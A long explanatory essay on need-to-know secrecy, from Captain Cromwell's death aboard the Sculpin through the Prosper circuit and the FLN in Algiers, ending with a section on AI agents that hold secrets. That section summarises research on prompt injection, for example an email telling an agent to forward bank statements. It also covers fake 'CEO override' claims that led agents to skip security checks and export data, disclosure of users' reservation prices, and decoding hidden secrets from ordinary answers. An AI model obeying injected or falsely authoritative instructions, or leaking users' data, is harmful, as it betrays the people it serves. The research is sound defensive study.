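Captain John P. Cromwell could not avoid the risk of capture, because his job was to command submarines from aboard one of them. He left Pearl Harbor aboard the Sculpin on 5 November 1943. According to the Submarine Force Museum's *CAPT John Philip Cromwell, CO USS SCULPIN*, he had a briefing that day on the coming invasion of Tarawa, in the Gilbert Islands. If headquarters gave the order, he was to form the Sculpin and two other submarines into a group and direct their attacks by radio.

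On 19 November a Japanese destroyer damaged the Sculpin so badly with depth charges that her captain, Commander Fred Connaway, decided to surface and fight. Shellfire killed him and several others. Lieutenant George Brown took command, decided to sink the submarine to keep her from the Japanese, and told Cromwell. According to Brown's report, quoted in the magazine Polaris (1979), Cromwell told him to go ahead but said he could not leave with the others because the Japanese might torture him into revealing information that would harm his shipmates at sea. Cromwell went down with the submarine.

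The US Navy's accounts agree on why Cromwell stayed aboard but differ on who gave the order to scuttle. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Sculpin (SS 191)*, which draws on survivors' statements, says that Brown did. The command's *USS Sculpin (SS-191)* says that Cromwell gave the order as the senior surviving officer. Brown's version is the better evidence because he was there and lived to report it. It also fits Cromwell's words in another Navy biography, *John Philip Cromwell*: "I can't go with you, I know too much."

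According to Cromwell's Medal of Honor citation, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *NH 51733 Captain John P. Cromwell, USN*, he alone in the task group knew the submarine strategy, the fleet's schedule and specific attack plans, and he feared revealing them under torture or drugs. A brave man might trust himself to refuse under torture, but courage helps less against a drug that weakens his judgement.

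The landing at Tarawa began on 20 November, the day after he died, so interrogators would have had very little time to get the plan out of him and use it. His knowledge of later operations and submarine tactics would have stayed useful for longer. The National Medal of Honor Museum says he also knew that the Navy was reading Japanese codes, though the citation does not mention this. If that is right, it was probably his most dangerous secret, because the Navy needed to keep reading those codes for the rest of the war.

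The men who left the submarine had far less to reveal, but this did not protect them. The destroyer picked up 42 men, and its crew threw one back into the sea because he was badly wounded. Interrogators at Truk, a Japanese naval base, questioned the other 41 for about ten days. According to Polaris, the interrogators beat the prisoners with clubs and fists, and treated the officers worst and the radar operators next worst. They were evidently using each man's job to guess how much he knew, so a captain travelling on a submarine that already had a commander would have stood out.

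One torpedoman, H. J. Thomas, tried to stop the beatings by inventing a secret island where American submarines refuelled. His shipmates repeated the story, and the interrogators searched for it on their charts, some from the previous century. This lie was harder to check than the one the cashier at Northampton told, because robbers could test a combination that same night, but nobody at Truk could easily prove that an island did not exist.

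Only 21 of the prisoners survived, because an American submarine sank one of the two ships taking them to Japan. The survivors faced more questioning at Ofuna, a secret interrogation camp. The Japanese moved them to an ordinary labour camp a few at a time, as they became convinced there was nothing more to learn. The men's ignorance eventually helped them, but only after weeks or months of mistreatment.

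Cromwell could not forget what he knew. In Bostrom's knowing-too-much hazard, somebody else usually wants the knowledge holder dead, but Cromwell himself decided that his survival was too dangerous to his own side. Others stayed aboard for different reasons. Ensign Fiedler, who was playing cards with a crewman when the order came to abandon ship, said that they preferred death to capture.

The Navy might have avoided putting Cromwell in this position. He needed detailed plans only if his group formed, and headquarters did not order that until 29 November, ten days after he died (although his citation credits him with establishing a line of submarines near Truk). Headquarters could have held back the wider plans until it gave that order and sent him only what he needed by radio. But every radio message risked interception by the Japanese, and a commander who understood the whole operation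 could act sensibly if he lost contact. The Ultra rule against postings with a risk of capture would not have helped him, because it came four months later and covered other theatres.

### Need-to-know in American government today

The American definition of need-to-know comes from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Someone in the executive branch must determine that a person requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. Access also requires a favourable background decision and a signed nondisclosure agreement. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not entitle its holder to read every Top Secret document.

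*Sensitive compartmented information* is classified material about or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analysis, which the government keeps within formal access systems. As with Ultra, officials admit people to each compartment individually. Officials withdraw access when the work ends, but people still know what they learned.

The main rule on private travel is Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in June 2017. It applies to people with access to classified information generally, not only to those admitted to compartments. They must normally submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad. Their agency can refuse if the trip poses an unacceptable risk and the agency cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the traveller or of the classified information. Unlike the Ultra regulations, which were concerned with the source, the directive also covers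 the traveller's safety.

An earlier directive, issued by the Director of Central Intelligence in 1991 for people with access to compartmented intelligence, dealt with capture more openly. It classed travel in combat zones and duty behind enemy lines as hazardous activities, and it provided for "risk of capture" briefings on how captors might force or trick people into talking. The briefings also suggested ways to respond, such as preparing a harmless account of their work in advance, whereas the Sculpin's crew had to invent theirs after they reached Truk.

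People with secrets can still be sent into danger. Intelligence officers and soldiers have to work where an enemy could seize them, and their agencies decide case by case how much they should know when they go.

### What withholding information costs

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, producing intelligence known as Magic. The congressional committee that investigated the attack found that officials had put the secrecy of the broken codes above the information in the messages. This left many policy-makers in Washington "completely oblivious" of the most relevant facts about Japan. The committee thought a careful paraphrase could have protected the source. It also pointed out that the government already trusted many technicians, translators and clerks with Magic, so it could have trusted senior officials too.

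The committee still accepted that Magic had to stay secret. Defenders of tight control could also point to the later Ultra rules, which delivered paraphrased intelligence to people who could not see the original. USCIB concluded that those rules protected the source and allowed the greatest possible use of it. However, the codebreaking authorities were judging their own system, and the French officers who protested for six months might have disagreed with that conclusion.

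Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had similar complaints. The physicist Leo Szilard argued that compartments had delayed the bomb by separating people whose ideas needed to be combined. Richard Feynman, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, described a more immediate danger in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that a chain reaction could start with much less uranium in water than in a bomb, and they were storing it in ways that could have caused a nuclear accident. The Army let Feynman explain the physics to them only after he said that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

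Feynman also supervised a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. This was nine times as fast, but the group also reorganised its work, so knowing the purpose was probably not the only cause.

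General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, defended the compartments in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). His rule was that each person should know everything needed for the job and nothing else. He claimed that this improved efficiency as well as security, because it made people "stick to their knitting". The Oak Ridge workers were told less than his rule required, since they needed to know about the water to do their job safely. Los Alamos would have given Groves a better argument for compartments. Scientists there talked more freely across divisions than he liked, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

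In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission objected more generally that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, had a US visa, but the government did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001, when he was already in the country. The Commission wanted agencies to share information by default, and complained that they punished officials for disclosing too much but rarely for sharing too little.

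Officials who favoured tighter access gained a counterargument in 2010, when WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 State Department cables. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied them from a network that a very large number of people could use. The State Department responded by cutting that network off from its cable database. But the leak did not refute the Commission's case about al-Mihdhar, because an agency can tell the FBI about one suspect without giving a junior analyst access to 250,000 cables.

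Leaks and spies are the main reasons for keeping secrets from colleagues at home. The risk of coercion adds little to these reasons, because an FBI agent in New York or a policy-maker in Washington is far less likely to face an enemy interrogator than a submarine officer near Truk. An agency worried about capture can withhold information from the few people it sends into danger and still share it with colleagues at home.

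## Resistance cells: the Prosper circuit and the FLN in Algiers

Members of a resistance movement live among the police who are hunting them, and some will be interrogated. The movement cannot keep people with secrets away from the enemy, as the Allies tried to do with officers who knew about Ultra, so it can only limit what each member can reveal.

The usual method is to divide the movement into *cells*, small groups whose members know few people outside their own. Government compartments follow a similar principle, but a government can keep a list of who has access to what. If a secret movement kept one, a single police raid could expose everybody on it. Members rely on a few habits instead:

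- They use cover names, so a prisoner who wants to betray a colleague may have no real name to give.
- A go-between, or *cut-out*, carries messages between two people who never meet. If the police arrest one of the two, they still have to find the go-between before they can reach the other.
- One person hides a message at a *dead drop* and another collects it later, so they need not even see each other.
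- Someone at a *letter-box*, usually a private address, takes in messages for others. This is convenient, but whoever lives there may learn to recognise everyone who calls.

### How far one arrest can spread

The following model is this reference's own illustration. Suppose that each person in a large network knows three others, and that those three do not know one another. When the police arrest someone, there is a probability p that the prisoner talks before the contacts can escape, and the police then arrest all of them. Otherwise the trail ends there. The average number of arrests builds up like this:

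1. The first prisoner knows three people, and so leads on average to 3p more arrests.
2. Each of those three knows only two people who are still free, because the third contact is the prisoner who gave them away. Each therefore leads on average to 2p more.
3. The same happens at every later step, so the total is 1 + 3p + 3p(2p) + 3p(2p)² + …, which adds up to 1 + 3p/(1 − 2p) if p is below one half.

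At p = 0.3, one arrest leads to an average of 3.25 arrests in all. At p = 0.45 the average is 14.5, and at 0.5 or above it has no limit. Above 0.5, the arrests can spread through the whole network, though they may still stop early if the first few prisoners stay silent. At p = 0.6, a single arrest has about a 42 per cent chance of starting a chain of arrests that would never end in an unlimited network.

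The number of contacts each person has matters as much as the prisoners' courage. If each person knows d others, and each arrest leads to the arrest of any given remaining contact with probability p, the average total number of arrests, including the first, is 1 + dp/(1 − (d − 1)p), provided that (d − 1)p is less than 1.

| People each member knows | Average arrests at p = 0.1 | Average arrests at p = 0.3 | No limit once p reaches |
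|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 11 | No limit | 0.11 |

At p = 0.3, increasing each person's contacts from three to four quadruples the average number of arrests. In a group where everybody knows ten others, one arrest would lead to an average of eleven arrests, including the first, even if nine in ten prisoners stayed silent. "Talking" here includes anything that leads the police to a contact, such as an address in a coat pocket.

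### Holding out until the knowledge expires

Movements have asked captured members to hold out for a limited time, because a prisoner who talks after contacts have moved house does them no harm. This is easier than never talking. In the model, the delay lowers p even if every prisoner eventually talks.

The best-known version comes from the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British secret service set up in 1940 to support sabotage and resistance in occupied countries. *Special Operations Executive*, a page on the teaching website Spartacus Educational, gives the rule as 48 hours of silence under interrogation. The official history, *SOE in France* (Foot, 1966), says SOE's instructors taught captured agents to stay silent and everyone else in a penetrated network to flee, but it gives no time limit when describing these duties. A prisoner's silence protects the others only if they use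 the time to get away.

SOE did teach the wider method. Trained to Be OSS Spy's *SOE Training* lists cells, cut-outs and the organiser's duties in an emergency among the topics of an SOE manual. At Beaulieu, in southern England, instructors in SS uniforms also woke trainees at night to interrogate them. Foot mentions one agent who scoffed at this and soon afterwards began two years in German concentration camps. Another on the same course believed the exercise had got him through a real interrogation years later.

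Some information stays useful to the police much longer than the rest. A meeting place is useless to them once the meeting is over, and an address once the tenant has left. But the location of buried weapons is useful until someone digs them up, and a prisoner can recognise a colleague's face for years. SOE trainees who failed the course had seen the other agents in their group, so SOE sent them to workshops in a remote part of the Scottish Highlands until those agents were out of danger.

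A prisoner can also be wrong about which information is out of date. *Playing the daft lassie with them* (Pattinson, 2006), a study of captured SOE agents, describes a young resister who gave up the address of a safe house under torture. He believed his colleagues no longer used it, but the Germans caught a woman wireless operator there.

Some agents held out far longer than 48 hours. Brian Rafferty, who led a network in central France, hid his nationality from the Germans for many weeks and gave nobody away. Others talked without much pressure. Foot thinks that many were relieved to discuss a secret they had kept for months, and that a few wanted their captors to know how important they had been. Interrogators also used what one prisoner had told them to persuade the next that they already knew everything, and hardly any prisoners thought to ask why they were still being questioned.

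### The collapse of Prosper

SOE called its networks in France circuits. A circuit usually started with an organiser, a courier and a wireless operator, who recruited French helpers. Prosper, named after the cover name of its organiser, Francis Suttill, began work around Paris in the autumn of 1942. By June 1943 its contacts stretched from Nantes, near the Atlantic, almost to the Belgian border.

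The Prosper circuit's members saw far too much of each other. Suttill, his wireless operator Gilbert Norman and their courier Andrée Borrel were nearly inseparable, and a second operator, Jack Agazarian, played cards with them most evenings. SOE had told Agazarian to keep away from other circuits, but he later reported sending messages for 24 agents, though he counted one of them twice under different names. Foot blames this partly on a shortage of trained operators, which forced separate circuits to share them. He also thinks the agents were lonely and wanted the company of people who knew who they really were.

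The Germans got close to the circuit several times before they broke it:

- In April 1943 they arrested Germaine Tambour, whose home had been a letter-box and meeting place. Foot counts ten agents who had been in contact with her. Suttill then tried to buy her and her sister out of prison for a million francs. The German policemen he was bribing produced two elderly prostitutes instead and asked for another half a million.
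- In May two German agents, posing as Dutch resisters in search of an escape route, walked in on a poker game in a Paris café. Norman, Borrel, Agazarian and his wife were all at the table, and nobody asked for a password. Part of this story comes at second hand from one of the Germans, but Agazarian's own report confirms that he arranged to meet the pair again.
- On 21 June German troops stopped a car south of the Loire that was carrying two newly arrived Canadian agents and two members of the circuit. In it they found a parcel of messages from London, in plain English, addressed to agents by their cover names. Some were instructions for Norman's wireless.

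Shortly after midnight on 24 June, German police arrested Norman and Borrel at the flat where Norman was staying. By ten that morning they had also arrested Suttill at a small hotel he had recently moved to. Only Norman and Borrel should have known that address. According to several Germans, Borrel never talked and Norman told them nothing useful for two days. Foot therefore suspects that one of them had written the address down or that the Germans had followed Suttill there, and in either case their silence could not have saved him.

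Norman's two days did help some people. Suttill had arranged to meet three other organisers within about 24 hours of his arrest, and all three escaped. One of them, Claude de Baissac, went to Borrel's flat to find out why nobody had come, and the concierge warned him that the Germans were upstairs. Another, France Antelme, moved to new lodgings and found a safer room for the wireless operator Noor Inayat Khan.

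Others wasted the time. Jean Worms, who ran a smaller circuit under Suttill, held a meeting about security on 30 June, after the arrests, but changed nothing. The Germans arrested him the next day at the black-market restaurant where he always ate. Suttill had cancelled all his letter-boxes and passwords on 19 June, but the Germans caught him before he could send out new ones. Inayat Khan had arrived from London with an address that Suttill had cancelled in February.

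The Germans also exploited the distance that was supposed to protect people. Norman's wireless kept transmitting after his arrest, and London could not tell who was operating it. When SOE asked for a contact address, the reply gave a flat in Paris. Agazarian, whom London had just sent back to France, lost a coin toss over who should visit it. The Germans arrested him there on 30 July and tortured him, but he told them nothing.

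The worst damage came from a bargain in which the Germans offered to execute only the leaders if those leaders told their followers to surrender the circuit's weapons. Norman spread the news of the pact and said that Suttill had agreed to it. On 19 July he arrived with three Germans at the home of Borrel's relatives, the Arend family, and asked for his wireless set. The father thought the Germans had changed sides and fetched most of it. The Germans took away his son, who ended up in Buchenwald. Foot considers 400 a conservative estimate of the arrests the pact caused, and other estimates go as high as 1,500.

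Cells give little protection when a prisoner's contacts still trust him. Norman did not have to know where every weapon was, because people who trusted him would fetch them if he asked. The weapons were also still in place weeks after his arrest, so knowing their locations was still useful after two days of silence.

### The dispute over Prosper's collapse

Many French families came to believe that the British had sacrificed the circuit to mislead Germany about the date of the invasion. Foot rejects this. He found that nobody trusted SOE's agents in France enough to use them for deception, and he points out that a secret British message to the German police would have set off inquiries in several other services. He had official help with his research, so readers who suspect a cover-up may not find him persuasive, but no good evidence supports the theory.

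The case against Henri Déricourt is stronger. The pilot who organised SOE's secret flights around Paris, he was also in contact with the German security service. Agents sent their reports to London on his aircraft, often with names and addresses in plain language. Hans Kieffer, the security service officer in charge of the case, swore after the war that Déricourt had let the Germans photograph this mail and that it was very useful when they questioned Suttill. Another German said Déricourt had no direct part in the collapse. A French military court acquitted him in 1948, after an SOE officer testified that Déricourt had reported his German contacts.

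The same German witnesses accused Norman. Kieffer said that Norman had made a very full statement, while Suttill had refused. But Kieffer also claimed to have got information from Borrel, who everyone else agrees said nothing. The Germans never raided a headquarters near the Place de la Concorde that Norman apparently knew about, and he later tried to escape. He probably did help the Germans, given the visits to people such as the Arends, but it is much less certain how much he revealed under interrogation.

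Foot puts most of the blame on the agents' carelessness and the circuit's rapid growth. The parcel in the car seems to explain why the Germans acted that week, and the card games and shared addresses are probably why they could reach so many people. The mail weakens his argument a little, because a member who had met only two colleagues was still in danger if one of them wrote down her address for London.

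His best evidence comes from the communist groups that received weapons from Suttill. They dealt with Suttill and Norman through couriers and cut-outs, and told neither man their leaders' names or where they stored the weapons. Almost all of them escaped arrest. The comparison is imperfect, since these groups also did without British-trained agents and presumably sent few reports on Déricourt's aircraft. But they belonged to the same network at the same time, and Norman could not give away what he did not know about them.

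### The FLN's pyramid in Algiers

The National Liberation Front (FLN), which fought France for Algeria's independence, followed the model much more closely. In 1956 it made Algiers an autonomous zone with about 5,000 members, three regions, and separate political, military and financial branches. In the usual description of its pyramid, each member knew only the person who had recruited him and the two people he had recruited. The FLN reportedly asked captured members to hold out for 24 hours.

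The FLN's bombing campaign in Algiers began on 30 September 1956. In January 1957 the French authorities gave police powers to paratroopers under General Jacques Massu, who tortured prisoners on a large scale with electricity and water. On 24 September they captured Yacef Saadi, who ran the bombing network from the Casbah, the city's old Muslim quarter, and by the autumn they had largely destroyed the FLN's organisation in Algiers. People still disagree about which of the paratroopers' methods was responsible.

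Massu defended torture in a 1971 memoir as a cruel necessity, but in 2000 he told Le Monde that it had not been indispensable. Paul Aussaresses, an intelligence officer under him, described in 2001 how he had tortured and killed prisoners, and maintained that torture had worked. The political scientist Darius Rejali argues in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that informers and control of the population mattered far more than torture. Massu and Aussaresses had reasons to believe their actions had been useful, but they also knew the operations at first hand, while Rejali reconstructed them from records and memoirs.

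Mass arrests helped the army get around the pyramid. Paul Teitgen, the senior civilian official responsible for the police in Algiers, signed about 24,000 detention orders. Soldiers who detained whole streets did not need one prisoner to lead them to the next. A cell system that can survive one arrest may also fail when many happen at once. If the soldiers happened to catch 500 FLN members in different parts of the pyramid, the formula would give about 1,600 arrests in all, even at p = 0.3. That is nearly a third of the organisation, though the total would be somewhat lower where the trails overlapped.

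Informers got around compartmentalization in another way. Captain Paul-Alain Léger recruited captured FLN members and sent them back into the Casbah. According to histories of the battle, one of them was a regional military chief, Hacène Ghandriche, who kept exchanging letters with Yacef as if he were still free. Communicating through go-betweens kept Yacef safely apart from his colleagues, but he could not see that Ghandriche was working for the French. London had had the same difficulty with Norman's wireless.

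The methods' contributions probably can't be separated, because the methods depended on one another. Mass arrests supplied people to interrogate, and torture or the threat of it helped to recruit some of the informers. An account that credits informers with Yacef's capture may therefore leave out how the army obtained them. No one knows how the same arrests would have turned out without torture. Torture's clearest result was the harm it did to people with nothing to tell. If all 5,000 members had been among Teitgen's 24,000 detainees, nearly four in five detainees would still have been non-members. Teitgen, whom the Gestapo had tortured during the Second World War, counted 3,024 people who disappeared after their arrest.

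### Why ignorance may not spare the prisoner

An interrogator cannot easily tell a prisoner who knows nothing from one who is refusing to talk. SOE agents used this. Harry Peulevé told the Germans that he was only a wireless operator who had lived in strict isolation, and they never found out that he had led more than 3,000 armed men. His story was believable because some wireless operators did live like that.

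Several women in Pattinson's study pretended to be silly girls who had stumbled into the Resistance. When the Germans arrested Blanche Charlet in 1942, she pretended to faint and claimed to know nothing about the work. They did not torture her, and she later escaped. The Germans caught Eileen Nearne at her wireless set, but she convinced them that she was a foolish shopgirl looking for excitement. They still held her under water in a bath until she passed out. Yvonne Baseden kept to her story of being a local typist, and her interrogators beat her, stamped on her bare toes in army boots and staged a mock execution. They never discovered that she was a British agent, which Pattinson believes saved her life.

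These lies did more to protect the secret than to spare the agents pain. They may also have made interrogators less willing to believe women who really were shopgirls or typists. Decoy wallets similarly endanger cryptocurrency owners who have nothing more to give, because attackers may not believe them.

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely analysed the interrogator's side of this in *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016), a game-theoretic model of a prisoner who may or may not have information. They assume that torture is costly to the interrogator and that he uses it only to learn something. He then faces two problems:

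- If a prisoner stays silent for long enough, the interrogator concludes that he probably knows nothing, and has no reason to go on. A prisoner who does know something can foresee this and hold out until then. The interrogator would get more information if he could bind himself to continue torturing people he believes to be innocent.
- If a prisoner reveals something, the interrogator learns that he has information and will want the rest. A prisoner who expects this has less reason to start talking. The interrogator would do better if he could promise to stop, but the prisoner has no reason to believe him.

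Baliga and Ely conclude that these problems greatly reduce the value of torture, sometimes to nothing. Their argument applies Schelling's point about commitment to the coercer, who is worse off because he is free to change his mind. The Prosper pact is a good example of the second problem, since the Germans promised to spare the circuit's followers but many of them died in the camps. The Germans killed both Norman, who helped them, and Agazarian, who refused.

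In the model, even an ignorant prisoner goes through the same opening period of coercion as everyone else, because his silence is evidence of ignorance only if a knowledgeable prisoner would probably have talked by then. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all prisoners know something, and that each day half of the knowledgeable prisoners who are still silent talk. After one silent day, the chance that a prisoner knows something falls from one half to one third. It falls to one fifth after two silent days and one ninth after three.

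The 48-hour rule makes this worse. If everyone who knows something stays silent for two days, an ignorant prisoner's silence over those days is no evidence of his ignorance, and the chance that he knows something is still one half on the third morning. The interrogator also knows that addresses are going out of date, so he has the most reason to use violence when he is least able to tell which prisoners know something. The rule protects colleagues who are still free but puts some prisoners at greater risk of violence.

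Real interrogators may behave worse than the model assumes. Some enjoy cruelty, and others want to frighten a whole population, so they may continue after they have stopped expecting an answer. *Interrogational Torture* (2012), by the political scientist John Schiemann, includes sadistic interrogators in its model. It finds that torture is likely to produce unreliable information and to be harsher and more frequent than its defenders suppose, partly because innocent prisoners have nothing to offer that would make it stop. Both models simplify heavily, and neither proves that torture failed in a particular case such as Algiers, but they explain why a prisoner's ignorance may do little to protect him.

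### Secrecy against coordination

Members of a movement would be much safer if they avoided each other altogether, but they would achieve nothing. Foot quotes an SOE note that "over-caution results in nothing done". If the FLN's 5,000 members had formed one strict pyramid, with two recruits under each person, it would have had thirteen levels. An order from the top would have been passed on up to twelve times, and a single arrest could have cut off everyone below the person arrested. Three regions and separate branches would have shortened the chain, but their leaders then had to know more.

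Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers studied this trade-off in *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2009). They score a network's coordination at 1 if all members can contact each other directly, and lower if messages need relaying. Their secrecy score is the average share of members who stay hidden after the police catch one member and find each of that member's links with some probability. The best network has the highest product of the two scores.

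For ten people whom the police are equally likely to catch, their measures give these results:

| Chance of finding each link | Everyone linked to everyone | Everyone linked only to one central person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

If links between members are hard to find, members do best to talk freely with one another. Once the chance of finding a link exceeds one half, they should communicate only through one central member. But that member is usually easier to catch than the others, because every message passes through him. When Lindelauf and his colleagues made a member's risk of exposure depend on his position in the network, the best structures looked like cells.

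Agazarian sent messages for people in several circuits, so the Germans had more to gain from catching him than from catching almost anyone he served. More wireless operators would have reduced that risk without slowing the circuits, but SOE did not have enough. The study leaves out such shortages and treats each network as fixed, whereas Prosper's members added contacts every week.

Too much distance can also lead members to mistake a friend for an enemy. In March 1944 what remained of Déricourt's organisation was running an escape route from a small Paris bar, where travellers identified themselves with a password. A stranger with a Germanic accent got stuck halfway through it, and the barman sent him away. Two days later another man with a similar accent gave the whole password and said he was "Toinot". Nobody at the bar had heard the name, so they assumed the Gestapo had found them. They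 closed the bar and shut down the route. Toinot was a genuine agent from Alsace, and London had sent him to the bar without telling the people who ran the route. He reached England by another route in April and complained that the correct password had got no response.

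## AI agents that are told a secret and told to keep it

A captured courier who knew an address could protect it only by refusing to talk. An AI agent with a password in its context also has to refuse to reveal it, although attackers use messages instead of violence.

A language model produces each answer from the text in its *context window*. For an agent that handles someone's email, that text might include the developer's instructions, the user's request, notes about the user, inbox messages and the output of any programs the agent has run. If a password appears anywhere in the window, the model can use it in an answer. An instruction to keep the password private is just more text in the same window. The instruction makes disclosure less likely but can't prevent it the way a time lock prevents someone from opening a vault at midnight.

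### How secrets get into the context window

AI agents are given some secrets on purpose, because an assistant needs the user's calendar to arrange a meeting or an account number to query a bill, but they can also receive secrets by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a computer service that a request is authorised. They studied agent skills, which are add-on packages that combine written instructions for the model with small programs it can run.

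The researchers sampled 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on a marketplace called SkillsMP. If a skill's text or code looked suspicious, they ran it on an isolated machine stocked with fake credentials, three times normally and three times with hostile instructions in the material it read. They found that 520 skills (3.1 per cent) exposed credentials. They judged 83 of these to be malicious and attributed the other 437 to mistakes.

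The most common mistake, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the 437 skills, was printing secrets to the screen. Programmers often print values to check that their code works, which is usually harmless because nobody else sees the output. But agent software copies the output into the context window, so the model can read a printed password and repeat it to anyone who asks. One skill, for connecting an agent to Google Workspace, printed the tokens that gave access to the user's account. Under a need-to-know rule, the model would have received those tokens only if someone had decided it needed them.

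Of the 437 skills, 237 leaked in at most one of their ordinary runs but in at least one of the runs with hostile instructions. One leak in three attacks was enough to count, so many of these skills may leak only occasionally. The search could also have missed some leaks because it did not track secrets copied between variables in the code. The 3.1 per cent figure covers only one marketplace and does not account for how many people used each skill.

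After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all the malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6 per cent of the cases of credentials written directly into code. But the old credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the software. Deleting a published credential does not make it secret again, so its owner has to replace it.

### Pressure without fear

A robber can make a cashier open a safe because she is afraid of being hurt, and a junior auditor may give in to a superior he believes is wrong because he wants to keep the superior's approval. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, argues that an AI agent has nothing to gain or lose, so pressure must affect it differently. On Wang's account, an agent that gives in is treating the other person's claim as information about the right answer.

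Wang gave twelve AI model versions the role of an auditor at a fictional manufacturer. Each estimated the correct balance of an account, and then someone objected, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. The agents changed their estimates when the objection came from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer from another firm, but mostly not when it came from the client's chief financial officer. When the partner or the client hinted at a career benefit, the agents changed their estimates less and described the offer as a threat to their independence.

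This fits the idea that self-interest does not influence the agents. But the models have presumably also learned from many texts that auditors should not accept favours, and Wang does not try to explain the agents' behaviour. Changing an estimate also differs from revealing a secret.

AI agents can leak information in response to ordinary requests from users with no hostile intent. *CI-Work* (2026) tested agents, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on office tasks. When the user stressed the task's importance and asked for thorough work, GPT-5 disclosed substantially more information that it should have withheld. When the user also listed sources to use, without removing the sensitive ones, GPT-5's rate of violations nearly doubled.

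The evidence is mixed on whether false claims of authority make agents break rules. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), claims of a "CEO override" or executive permission reduced agents' compliance with rules by nearly 49 per cent on average. Agents skipped security checks or exported sensitive data without encryption. Most of the models were old by 2026 standards, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 more recent models with public weights in simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds and medical bills. Neither false claims of authority nor false deadlines had a significant effect on how often these agents breached their duties to the user.

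Newer models may be harder to fool, but the claims also came from different people. A supposed chief executive speaks for the agent's own organisation, whereas in Liu's study the other side in a negotiation cited an invented legal or policy limit. Wang's agents likewise resisted the client but gave way to colleagues. An attacker may therefore do better by posing as someone on the agent's own side than by claiming a high rank.

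There is much less evidence about threats. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that threatening prompts exposed weaknesses in some cases and improved performance in others. It describes these results as correlational, because a threat also makes a prompt more complex and draws attention to the task. A language model learns from the writing of people who respond to threats, so a threat could change its answers even if the model feels no fear.

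A fairer test would change only the threat. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses this kind of design to study how models respond to repeated pushing. A simulated user asks a question and then presses for a particular answer three more times, each time more directly. These pushes are worded the same way in all 13 conditions, but in 12 of them an extra opening comes first, such as an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. A similar test of secrets could make the same demand on its own, after a threat, and after a harmless sentence of equal length.

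### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means placing text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. For example, an email might contain a sentence telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements. The model receives the email and the user's request as text in the same context window, and it may act on the wrong one. SOE had a similar problem with Gilbert Norman's captured wireless, because London trusted whatever came through it.

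An attacker using injection only has to get the agent to treat a stranger's instruction as legitimate, which takes neither fear nor persuasion. In Liu's negotiations, injection was the most effective tactic on average, though some other tactic worked better on 9 of the 17 models. Compared with a cooperative opponent, injection raised the share of negotiations in which the agent breached a duty by 16 percentage points, while questions designed to extract information raised it by 4. Agents obeyed the injected instruction between 5 and 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

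Liu ran the models with reasoning turned off or set low, so they might have done better with more reasoning. The models also gave away secrets without any injection. Each knew the worst price its user would accept and disclosed it in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. The simulated opponent then offered exactly that price. This is the house buyer's position in Schelling's example, except that the buyer's own representative has told the seller the most he will pay.

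### Recovering a secret from ordinary answers

An agent can refuse every request for a secret and still give some of it away. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) showed this with eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers put a random number in each model's instructions and told the model never to reveal, hint at or encode it.

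First they asked for the number directly, trying five requests, some of them aggressive, for each of four secrets on each of the eight models. All 160 attempts failed. Some models acknowledged having confidential instructions, and others denied having a secret.

The rest of the experiment used ordinary requests that did not mention the secret. It worked like this:

1. The researchers chose secrets of their own, gave them to a model and collected its answers to routine tasks, such as writing a recipe or listing random numbers.
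2. They trained a *decoder*, a much smaller language model, to guess the secret from the answers. They could do this because they knew the secret behind each training example.
3. They tested the decoder on answers it had not seen and compared its guesses with the real secrets.

| Digits in the secret | Chance of guessing | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | All secrets recovered on six of the eight models |
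| 2 | 1% | All secrets recovered on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | 0.01% | 82% recovered on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 | 10% for each digit | 41% of digits recovered on Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The four-digit result is more impressive than the perfect scores because most of the four-digit secrets were not in the decoder's training data. There are only 100 possible two-digit secrets, and the decoder had trained on examples of every one in the test. The researchers recovered 82 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 when they chose each request according to the digits they had already guessed, and 44 per cent when they did not.

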